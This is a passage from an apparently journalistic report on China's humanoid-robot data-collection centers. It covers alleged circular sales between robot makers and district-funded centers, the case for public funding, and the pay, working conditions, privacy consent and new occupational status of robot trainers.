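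The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has repeatedly warned against this kind of rush. Yicai reported that the commission called for robot projects to suit local conditions and for places not to follow the trend blindly. The warning is compatible with the five-year plan, which calls for coordinated sites rather than one in every city. But a district competing for robot companies gains little from a neighboring district's center, so each has a reason to build its own.

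At the end of April 2026, the research firm Interact Analysis counted at least 90 centers in China, in use or planned, for collecting humanoid robot data and training robots, and 64 of them were operating. Two months later, a government institute counted more than 70 operating sites. New construction probably explains some of the increase, but the institute counted training grounds for embodied AI in general, so the two totals may not cover the same sites.

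Data centers have become an important market for the robot makers that are supposed to benefit from the data. At least 13 of the 64 operating centers had 100 or more robots each, or at least 1,300 in total. That is equal to about 7 percent of the 18,000 humanoid robots that the research firm IDC counted in worldwide shipments for 2025. AgiBot's robots were in at least 30 of the centers in use or planned, and Leju, Unitree and UBTECH had each helped build more than ten.

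Sales to industry are small even at stronger companies. Unitree is profitable, but industrial uses accounted for only 9 percent of its humanoid robot revenue in the first three quarters of 2025, and research and education for nearly 74 percent, Caijing reported. Much of the demand for humanoid robots comes from organizations that study them, teach with them or train them.

### How a circular sale would work

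Critics say some of the demand from data centers is circular. DoNews' *机器人的数据生意* (2026) reports that the Financial Times used the term "circular financing" in August 2026 for an arrangement in which a robot maker and a local government set up a center together, the center buys the maker's robots, and the maker buys the data. People in the industry described much the same arrangement to Yicai and National Business Daily.

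Suppose a district company buys 100 robots at 300,000 yuan each and spends 10 million yuan on trainers, rent and electricity over a year. At the end of the year, the robot maker buys the recordings for 6 million yuan.

| Step | Public side's cash, million yuan | Robot maker's cash, million yuan | Revenue recorded, million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The district company buys the robots | −30 | +30 | 30, by the maker |
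| 2. The center pays for a year of recording | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The maker buys the data | +6 | −6 | 6, by the center |
| Total | −34 | +24 | 36 |

The maker can report 30 million yuan of revenue and 100 robots shipped, the center can report 6 million yuan of data sales, and the district can report a new industry. The maker and the center have together recorded 36 million yuan of revenue without a customer who wants a robot to do a job. Nearly all the money came from the district, which has spent a net 34 million yuan and owns 100 used robots. If the robots cost 18 million yuan to make, which would give the maker roughly Leju's gross margin, the maker has 6 million yuan left after buying the data.

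None of this is necessarily improper. The robots exist, people recorded the data, and a robot maker is an obvious customer for recordings made on its own robots. If the maker would have paid 6 million yuan for the data without having sold the robots, both sales were real. But if the data were worth only 2 million to the maker, the other 4 million was a disguised discount on the robots.

Chinese accounting rules, like international standards, require a company that pays its own customer to subtract the payment from revenue unless it receives a distinct good or service in return. Even then, it must subtract any amount above fair value. In the example, the maker should therefore report 26 million yuan from the robots instead of 30 million. An auditor could check the price against the usual 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour for robot data. At those rates, 6 million yuan should buy 6,000 to 12,000 hours,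 so a delivery of 2,000 hours would need a good explanation. The check becomes much harder if a friendly supplier or investor buys the data instead of the maker.

Robot makers commonly promise to buy a certain amount of data over several years, then delay the purchase or push for a lower price, the data trader Lao Tai told Caijing, according to ifeng Tech's *今年流水或近亿元，机器人数采商却担心生意撑不到明年* (2026). By then the center has already paid for its robots and staff, and other companies can't easily use the recordings. If makers try to avoid these purchases, the data are probably worth less to them than the agreed price, and local governments may be losing out in these deals rather than willingly helping to inflate sales.

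One person in the industry told National Business Daily that the loop had been a clear business model. The government would accumulate data, companies would train their models on it, and income from useful robots would eventually cover the costs. In this person's account, the last step failed because robots could not yet do the work, which left the data with little value. Another person saw buying robots first and recording with them later as part of the industry's early experiments, when models and methods were less mature. Both accounts describe a bad bet on the technology, which can produce the same pattern of payments as an attempt to mislead investors.

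### Trades on paper

In Caijing's report of 10 October 2026, Lao Tai said that he had helped a robot company by signing contracts worth several million yuan, in which one side bought hardware and the other bought data. Neither side delivered anything, but the money passed from one to the other and back, so both could report revenue. He knew that this carried financial and tax risks and said he did it to "make a friend".

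In the more elaborate versions he described, money passes through three or four companies, including parts makers and subsidiaries, before returning to the first company. Companies can also inflate prices. A buyer might pay a list price of 1 million yuan for equipment worth 600,000 and get 400,000 back by another route. Lao Tai said that several robot companies preparing to list had approached him about buying from each other. More than 20 were planning to list in Hong Kong in 2026, and regulators had begun to look more closely at whether their orders were real and likely to continue.

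He admits to taking part, which makes his account unusually credible in one respect, but he is anonymous and, as ifeng Tech points out, the report names none of the companies. The trades he described were also between private businesses. Evidence of paper trades elsewhere doesn't apply to a public data center like phase two, because robots arrive there and people record with them every day.

*80%的具身订单可能是假的，缺订单正让赛道疯狂* (宋, 2026) makes the most sweeping claim, that four-fifths of the industry's orders may be fake. 宋 contrasts more than 120,000 intended orders for humanoid robots in China in January 2026 with worldwide shipments of 18,000 in 2025. This compares future orders with past deliveries, so it can't show that any order is fake. 宋 is more convincing in pointing out that companies use "order" loosely, to cover non-binding letters of intent, multi-year framework agreements, and small trial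 purchases.

Some investors have started to check for themselves whether the customer exists, what kind of contract it signed, whether it paid a deposit, and whether it received and accepted the robots. Phase two has a named buyer and a sales contract, and at least part of the order has been delivered, so it is not a fake order in Song's sense. This doesn't show whether it will lead to another order.

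### Shao Tianlan's accusation and Galbot's reply

The dispute became public in September 2026 through a social media post by Shao Tianlan, founder of Mech-Mind, which makes vision systems for industrial robots. Shao wrote that some embodied AI companies used data centers and deals with local governments, investors and suppliers to create "false, unsustainable revenue". Shao argued that these companies had no product with market demand, relied on publicity and rushed to list within two or three years of their founding. In the comments, Shao named Galbot, the company behind the robot-staffed convenience pods.

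Galbot responded on 10 September that it would not take part in a pointless war of words and would concentrate on its technology and on putting robots to work. It also reported the remarks to the police, which shows that it took the matter seriously but is not evidence for either side. As reported, the statement did not break down Galbot's revenue by customer, so it didn't answer the central point.

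Shao has an interest in the dispute because Mech-Mind competes with companies like Galbot for investors' money and would gain if investors came to distrust those companies' sales. Mech-Mind listed in Hong Kong on 1 September, raising 300 million US dollars, and its shares then came under pressure. Several people in the industry with less at stake supported the general criticism, telling Yicai that selling robots to a center and buying back its data was almost an open secret. The practice is therefore likely to be common, but their accounts don't establish whether Galbot does it.

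No regulator or auditor is known to have found that Galbot, Leju or the Shijingshan center took part in circular sales. For phase two, the first step of the example is well documented, since a public company bought the robots. There is no public evidence for the third step, that Leju agreed to buy the data back. A public purchase alone doesn't show a circular sale, because a government can buy robots to equip a training center, just as it buys microscopes to equip a laboratory.

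Shao's word "unsustainable" is easier to defend than "false". A company that sells a district 100 robots this year needs to sell more next year to keep growing, and the district already has its robots. The unfinished part of the Shijingshan contract can support Leju's revenue for a while, but after that Leju will need new centers or other kinds of customers. Zheng Lei, chief economist at the Samoyed Cloud technology group, describes a weak market rather than a dishonest one. He told the outlet AI蓝媒汇, in an article carried by 钛媒体, that robot makers rely on government and research buyers because the technology is immature, the costs are too high and there are few practical uses.

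### The case for public money

The best economic argument for public funding is that companies will record too little data if each has to pay for it alone. A dataset can help many developers, but the company that records it bears the full cost and captures only part of the benefit. Sharing the data helps its rivals, while keeping it private means each rival has to record much the same movements again. A public center that shares its recordings widely can avoid some of this duplication.

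It can also spare start-ups the cost of building their own center, as the shared base in Hangzhou does. 斯马克开源 compares training grounds to the solar plants and charging stations that China paid for before those industries could support themselves. The column argues that people criticized that spending every time, but that it always left something useful behind.

The comparison is fair on timing but weaker on durability. A solar panel keeps producing electricity after the subsidy ends. Recordings made on one robot may lose most of their value when its maker releases a new model, and phase one replaced its whole method after about 17 months. Public money for data is safer when spent on things that will outlast a particular robot, such as common file formats, tests and recordings of people.

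Huang Darong, who runs a data start-up, told the outlet 霞光社, in an interview that DoNews carried, that two Chinese companies could each collect a million hours a month, but that few Chinese developers would buy first-person video in large quantities because they lacked the money. Huang sells data, so he benefits if his customers have more to spend. If he is right, first-person video lacks paying buyers rather than collectors, and giving developers vouchers to spend at any supplier might do more good than building another center. Developers would choose the data they needed, and centers would have to compete for their business. The case for public facilities is stronger for touch data and other recordings that need expensive equipment.

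Another advantage of public buying is that people can examine it, whereas the details of a private company's purchase would probably have stayed confidential. The tender revealed the price of phase two, and Leju's listing application revealed the customer, the revenue and the unfinished contract. 斯马克开源 praises Leju for this disclosure and argues that a mature industry may still have deals between related parties, but outsiders can see them. Disclosure doesn't make a purchase worthwhile, but it allows people to question this one.

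Some officials seem to be asking those questions already. An anonymous employee of a robot maker told Yicai that local governments had not understood data collection in 2025. They had since found, the employee said, that earlier recordings were useless and that sales did not justify the cost. This is one person's impression, but more cautious buyers would benefit centers that make useful data.

### Telling infrastructure from disguised subsidy

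Who uses a center's data, and on what terms, is a better test of its value than profit alone, because a center can lose money and still be useful, as public libraries do.

| Question | Points to useful infrastructure | Points to disguised subsidy | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the data? | Companies with no tie to the robot's maker or the district | Mainly the maker, its investors or its suppliers | Buyers not public |
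| At what price does the maker buy? | The market rate for the hours delivered | Far above it, or under a promise tied to the robot sale | No purchase on record |
| Who can use the site? | Any developer, including the maker's rivals, on published terms | In practice, only the maker | One make of robot; access terms not public |
| Do the data improve robots? | Tests compare models trained with and without them | The center reports only entries and visitors | No published tests |
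| What happens when support ends? | Users pay to keep the site open | The robots stand idle or leave | Too early to tell |

The first two questions matter most for the charge of circular sales, and the district could answer them without revealing trade secrets. It could publish the hours of recordings sold each year, the average price, the share bought by companies connected to Leju or the district, and any promise by Leju to buy data. If unrelated companies bought most of the recordings at market prices, the charge would be false for phase two, even if the site lost money.

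The answer to the fourth question could justify the spending. A founder of a robot company told National Business Daily that data from these centers could teach a robot to drive a screw but was unlikely to produce a general-purpose robot brain. A district might reasonably pay for data that teaches robots to drive screws if local factories need that work done. It would need to compare the cost with the result, for example by training one model with phase two's recordings and another without them, then testing both at the same workstation.

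Leju's next accounts should help show whether demand will last. They will show how much more revenue came from the Shijingshan contract and whether factories and shops bought more Kuavo robots than the 6.9 million yuan's worth that industry bought in 2025. If the largest customer is again a public company building a new data center, Leju's sales will still depend on whether local governments are willing to build more of these centers.

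## The work, pay and status of robot trainers

### A day of recording

When phase one opened in spring 2025, its trainers worked in groups from a daily list of 20 to 30 tasks, such as grabbing bottles, pulling out tissues, turning screws and pressing buttons, according to the Fujian newspaper 海峡都市报's digest of reports from the site, *揭秘人形机器人“学校”* (2025). One trainer spent ten minutes getting a robot to stand one bottle on top of another. He made nearly ten attempts, dropped the bottle twice, and changed the angle of the robot's arm to make the next attempts steadier. The robots did little else for the first three days, working eight hours a day.

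At that pace, a trainer would need about five hours to record the 240 entries a day that phase two's stated output requires from each robot. The time on site could be much longer. An intern who records data with wearable equipment in Shanghai told China Business Journal (*数据“采矿人”的兴起和物理AI“淘金”的降本博弈*, 2026) that a target of five recorded hours meant about 11 hours on site. Collectors there need a rest after every half hour of recording, and the network connection sometimes fails. Phase two's trainers, however, work in pairs and can take turns.

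Their tasks are longer than stacking bottles, but the routine is similar. Zhao Ran, the 22-year-old who teaches a robot to clear fruit from a table, has to show it the same movement repeatedly. When an attempt fails, the trainer looks for a better movement, as Han Weiqi did with the zipper that kept catching. Zhang Yusong, another phase-two trainer, told Hou that the work can be like teaching a toddler through trial and error, demonstration and correction.

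Zhang also said that physical stamina helps. There are no public figures on strain or injuries at the center, but a trainer in Qingdao has described how the hand controllers affect her hands. Workers' Daily's *我是机器人的“班主任”* (2026) reports that Tan Ning, who has a degree in education, repeats one movement 1,000 times while a computer keeps count. The skin between her thumb and forefinger aches and then goes numb, and by the end of the day her fingers are stiff and half-bent. The newspaper, which belongs to China's official trade-union federation, presents this as a source of pride rather than a health problem. It also reports that she makes several thousand recordings a day. Even 2,000 in eight hours would leave only 14 seconds for each, so the reporter was probably counting single grasps.

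At the rebuilt phase one, staff in motion-capture suits do the walking and lifting themselves, which probably strains their backs more and their fingers less.

### Who gets the job

Zhang told Hou that the job doesn't require much formal education, though a background in mechanics or computers is useful. New trainers can work alone after one or two days of instruction and need about a month to become fully proficient. Zhang Qinfeng, who ran the site when it opened, said that a new collector in phase one could learn the basic controls in an hour, while teaching a robot a skill took at least a week.

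The first group of about 30 included people from telecommunications and real estate, and students from North China University of Technology. Zhang Qinfeng said robot companies had often used their development engineers to record data, which was expensive. The job therefore exists largely because people with much less training can do it for less money. That makes the job accessible, but also lets an employer replace a trainer within days.

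Some employers elsewhere select applicants more for their physical traits than for their résumés. *给机器人打工了一天，我们体验上了AI时代最魔幻的工作* (2026), by the technology blogger 数字生命卡兹克, describes how a colleague applied for a day job operating robots in mid-2026 and went through a group interview with more than 20 people, nearly all of whom passed. The interviewers checked height and weight, asked whether virtual reality made applicants sick, and wanted people whose hands fitted a fixed size of recording glove.

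Phase two had 110 employees in December 2025 and nearly 200 trainers three months later, so it has clearly been hiring. These figures don't show turnover, because the site could have hired many more than 90 people if others were leaving.

Robot trainers' jobs may not be secure. After RealMan removed the robots from phase one in August 2026, most of the work that the trainers knew how to do was no longer available there. It is not publicly known how many of them moved to Changzhou, joined another phase or lost their jobs.

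### Pay and hours

Pay, contracts and turnover at the Shijingshan center are not public. The only reported working hours are eight a day, from when phase one opened. Pay figures from other Chinese employers give a rough idea of the market but may not match Shijingshan's, and several are for recording with wearable devices rather than teleoperation.

数字生命卡兹克's colleague tried the job closest to phase two's, steering a two-armed robot with hand controllers. Workers had to hand in their phones at the door. Full-time staff worked harder and often did overtime for extra pay. In Shenzhen, collectors wear a camera helmet weighing more than a kilogram and a battery pack on the belt for eight hours a day, according to 深圳微时光's *我在深圳，给机器人当“老师”，月入八千* (2026).

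| Date | Work | Hours | Pay in yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Experienced collector in a small city, with wearable equipment | Not reported | 6,000–7,000 a month; about 5,000 in slow months | Yicai Global |
| June 2026 | Teleoperation, hired by the day | 9:00 to 18:30 | 200–250 a day | 数字生命卡兹克 |
| August 2026 | Collector in Shenzhen with a head camera | 8 a day | 6,000–7,000 a month | 深圳微时光 |
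| September 2026 | Intern at a data factory in Shanghai | About 11 a day | 4,000–5,000 a month | China Business Journal |
| September 2026 | Advertised full-time job combining first-person recording and teleoperation | Weekends off | 8,000–12,000 a month, plus social insurance | China Business Journal |

The type of contract seems to affect pay more than the task does. Assuming 22 working days a month, the Shanghai intern earns about 17 to 21 yuan an hour (around 3 US dollars). The day job pays 21 to 26 yuan for each hour on site. The advertised full-time job would pay 45 to 68 yuan an hour for eight-hour days, although employers may advertise salaries that few people reach.

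The earlier estimate of what phase two's data costs assumed that each trainer costs 100,000 yuan a year, including insurance. A salary of 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month fits that assumption fairly well. If phase two pays closer to the top of the advertised range and a trainer costs 150,000 yuan, an hour of data costs about 670 yuan at full output instead of 520. Decent pay for trainers would use up much of the margin at current data prices.

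The only clue about turnover comes from an October article on the trade in general, 钛媒体's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*. According to its introduction, some collectors find the job cool and some leave within a month. The article doesn't give a turnover rate for any employer.

### How a day's pay shrinks

Many people now record without going to a center. Wang Xiaohua, a 62-year-old retiree in Baicheng, in northeastern China, wears a light headband while she cooks, wipes tables and folds clothes. She picks tasks online each day, learns the next day how many of her hours passed inspection, and gets paid at the end of the month. Her recordings go to a Beijing company, 基元智航, which pays 70 yuan for each valid hour, according to Beijing Daily's *数据采集员上岗给机器人当“老师”* (2026). Some regions add a subsidy.

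Pay depends heavily on how many recorded hours count as valid. Beijing Daily also interviewed a mother of two, surnamed Li, who records for about six hours each weekday and earns a little over 4,000 yuan a month. At 70 yuan an hour, 22 such days would bring in 9,240 yuan if every hour counted. If Li receives the same rate, only about half of her hours count.

Losing a recording would not be unusual. Ma and colleagues discarded about half of the human video they started with, and in Shenzhen a single face or stray sound can void a recording that lasted tens of minutes. At 70 yuan an hour, a home collector loses 35 yuan when a half-hour recording is voided, while a center employee on a fixed wage loses nothing because the employer has already paid for the time.

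Agents can reduce earnings further. Labor companies that hire directly offer 200 to 300 yuan for five to eight hours. A worker called Xiaopan, who found a job through an agent in July, earned 15 yuan an hour. Xiaopan took home 147 yuan after an insurance deduction, which implies a day of about ten hours.

The table below compares these arrangements, assuming the home collector spends one hour preparing and five recording. Beijing Daily reported the pay rates, but the rejection rates are illustrative.

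| Arrangement | Time spent | Pay for the day | Pay per hour spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, one-fifth of recordings rejected | 6 hours | 4 valid hours × 70 = 280 yuan | 47 yuan |
| At home, half of recordings rejected | 6 hours | 2.5 valid hours × 70 = 175 yuan | 29 yuan |
| Hired directly by the day | 8 hours | 200–300 yuan | 25–38 yuan |
| Hired through an agent | About 10 hours | 147 yuan | 15 yuan |

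Home recording can therefore pay better per hour than a day job if the company accepts most of the work. It also lets people choose their hours. One mother told Yicai Global that she records while her children are asleep, using a gripper to pick up toy cars and building blocks. Her employer, Longyu Big Data, advertises 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month for home collectors, who make up nearly 60 percent of its team of about 100.

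But the 70 yuan rate may not last. By October, unprocessed head-camera video was selling for far less, so a company can pay collectors that much only if it has other funding or sells something better, such as labeled recordings made with two cameras and gloves.

### Consent in homes and workplaces

In phase two, the robot's cameras mostly film a mock room and the robot's hands. A head camera worn in a real home kitchen can also film family photographs, medicine packets, children and guests. The wearer has agreed to the recording, but the others in the room may not have.

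China's Personal Information Protection Law generally requires informed and voluntary consent, and a parent's consent for children under 14. Companies reduce the problem of consent by rejecting footage that shows faces. In Shenzhen, collectors in supermarkets may not meet anyone's eye or answer a question while they record. These rules keep the buyer's dataset clean but protect shoppers less, because the camera has already filmed them by the time an inspector rejects the recording. Their privacy then depends on whether the company deletes it.

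Software can blur faces automatically. Xie Siyuan, managing director of the investment firm 沂景资本, told China Business Journal that developers of self-driving cars had already made such tools mature enough to use, though the tools wouldn't remove every risk. Blurring faces doesn't hide the layout of a home or a distinctive voice.

Recordings are also hard to take back. Yao Maoqing, chief executive of the data company 觅蜂科技, described two kinds of sale. Customers can buy only the right to use the data, without being allowed to resell them, or they can buy the data outright and resell them freely, in which case the supplier has to remove its own copy. The law lets collectors withdraw their consent, but if one asks for a kitchen video back after an outright sale, the supplier no longer has it. Someone may also have trained a model on it by then.

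Factory workers have less freedom to refuse, because the request comes from their employer. 数字生命卡兹克 describes a video from an Indian factory in which everyone on a sewing line wears a head camera. In Wuxi, companies can earn computing credit by opening their workstations for recording, and the reported rewards go to the company rather than to workers. Chinese law allows an employer to use some personal information without consent when it needs it to manage staff, but selling film of their work to robot developers is hard to justify as staff management. A fair arrangement would pay workers separately and let them refuse without losing shifts.

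### The occupation recognized in September

On 9 September 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security and other departments recognized 11 new occupations, including embodied-intelligence robot application technician (Xinhua, *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles*, 2026). The technician occupation includes two trades, robot data collector (具身智能机器人数据采集员) and robot trainer (具身智能机器人训练师).

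The ministry had published its definition in July for public comment. 央视新闻's *人社部拟发布12个新职业 具体有哪些？* (2026) reproduced the text, which covers people who use teleoperation equipment, digital mapping tools and simulation platforms. They collect and process data, fine-tune and adapt models, install and debug systems on site, and monitor and improve their performance. Chinese state media gave almost the same definition after the official recognition.

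Most of what reporters have seen trainers do at Shijingshan falls under the first of those duties. Someone who steers a gripper all day is officially a data collector, even if the employer calls the job "robot trainer". The grander title is common in job advertisements, so applicants would benefit from asking which of the four duties a job includes.

Recognition has changed little so far. Ma (2026) reported in *China recognizes 11 new occupations including embodied intelligence robot technician* that the ministry still has to write national standards, which will guide vocational courses, training and the assessment of skills. 吴 (2026) adds in *反映新技术发展方向 具身智能机器人应用技术员等11个新职业正式发布* that the ministry wants to speed up this work and create clearer career paths. A standard could help experienced trainers prove their skills to a new employer. But the announced measures don't set a rate of pay, limit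 rejections or require agents to provide a contract. China has recognized 121 new occupations since 2019, so being on the list doesn't indicate exceptional demand.

A certificate already exists, and it came out two weeks before the recognition. The industry ministry's education and examination center developed it with Leju, phase two's robot maker. Workers' Daily describes three levels:

| Level | What the holder should be able to do |
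|---|---|
| Junior | Basic set-up, remote control, data collection and labeling |
| Intermediate | Fault diagnosis, complex operation, data management, and running models on the robot's own hardware |
| Senior | Equipment maintenance, processing several types of data together, and improving deployed models |

The certificate outlines a way to move from recording to engineering, which the job itself has lacked. It is separate from the national standard, which the human resources ministry has not yet written, and there is no evidence yet that employers pay holders more. Leju also stands to gain from training people to use equipment like its own.

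### A technical career or a stopgap

Optimists can point to Jiang Zebin, a technician at a humanoid robot center in Ningbo, south of Shanghai. Jiang collects data and assigns tasks in the early morning, cleans the previous day's recordings and starts training a model before noon, reads research papers in the afternoon, and tests the model on a robot in the evening. People's Daily's *具身智能机器人应用技术员：把机器人“教”进真实世界* (2026) reports that the center has 184 permanent staff in this occupation. In Chongqing, Tang Zixiang teaches a robot arm to operate electrical cabinets, first in simulation and then on the real machine. Tang also has to work out what counts as success on site and when a person should step in, according to Xinhua's *具身智能机器人应用技术员：给机器人当“老师”* (2026).

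These are technical careers, but Jiang's job is not an obvious next step for someone who learned to operate a robot in two days. Jiang has a robotics-related degree from the Technical University of Munich and did internships at Huawei and BMW. People's Daily acknowledges that no established training route exists and that the first technicians taught themselves much of the work.

When phase one opened at Shijingshan in 2025, Zhang Qinfeng expected robot training to create at least several dozen kinds of job. He said that student interns could move on to more complex work, such as data analysis, after their internships, and that the center was willing to hire them. But those interns were already at university, and the site has since changed its main partner and its method.

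The pessimists have better evidence on the recording work itself. In Shenzhen, monthly pay fell from 8,000 to 10,000 yuan, when companies were competing for collectors, to 6,000 to 7,000 yuan once they had standardized the work and moved to hourly or piece rates. 深圳微时光 found no path to promotion, and most of the young collectors saw the job as a way to get through a bad job market. Wang Huijun, who runs the data company Boyue, told Yicai Global that such jobs would increasingly move to smaller cities, where land and labor are cheaper. That would help workers there but not trainers in Beijing.

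Wearable equipment makes the move easier because a collector no longer needs a robot or a mock room. By September, Yao's company had produced 20,000 sets and collected a million valid hours. That averages only 50 hours per set, or about ten days of work at the Shanghai intern's target, though some of the sets were new.

The new equipment still requires people, so it threatens jobs mainly by making each person more productive. In the EgoMimic project, people made about ten times as many demonstrations an hour with their own hands as by controlling a robot. At that rate, developers will need fewer people unless they want more than ten times as many demonstrations. Yao and Xie both expect developers to need data from real robots in the later stages of training, which would keep some teleoperators employed. Their role would be smaller than in phase one, which used to record everything on robots.

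The shortage of data doesn't guarantee work for everyone else, because developers will find a cheaper way to get the data or do without it. Gao Shaolong, chief executive of 基元智航, told Beijing Daily that a general-purpose robot would need 10 billion hours of real interaction data. At 70 yuan an hour, the collectors alone would cost 700 billion yuan, more than 300 times the 2.1 billion yuan that Zheshang Securities forecast for China's entire collection market in 2026.

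Gao also said his company could call on nearly a million part-time collectors. If each recorded one valid hour a week, their pay would total about 3.6 billion yuan a year, also more than that forecast. Most of them must therefore work rarely or not at all, so the number is better evidence of how many people want the income than of how many jobs exist.

Demand for people who can install, troubleshoot and repair robots should grow if companies use more of them. During the October holiday, a museum guide robot that Jiang had trained worked without an operator on site while staff monitored it remotely. Repetitive recording, by contrast, looks more like a job for a few years, at least in a city as expensive as Beijing.

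When the recording work ends, some trainers may have helped automate the other jobs they could take. Collectors in Shenzhen compare the job with factory work, and robots are practicing factory work, shelf stocking and parcel sorting. Wang Yanan, who delivered food before he joined Boyue, has already moved from recording data for self-driving cars to recording it for robots. The danger is not immediate, because few humanoid robots work reliably on production lines yet. Recording jobs will probably disappear before most factory jobs do, so trainers should be able to take factory work for a while.
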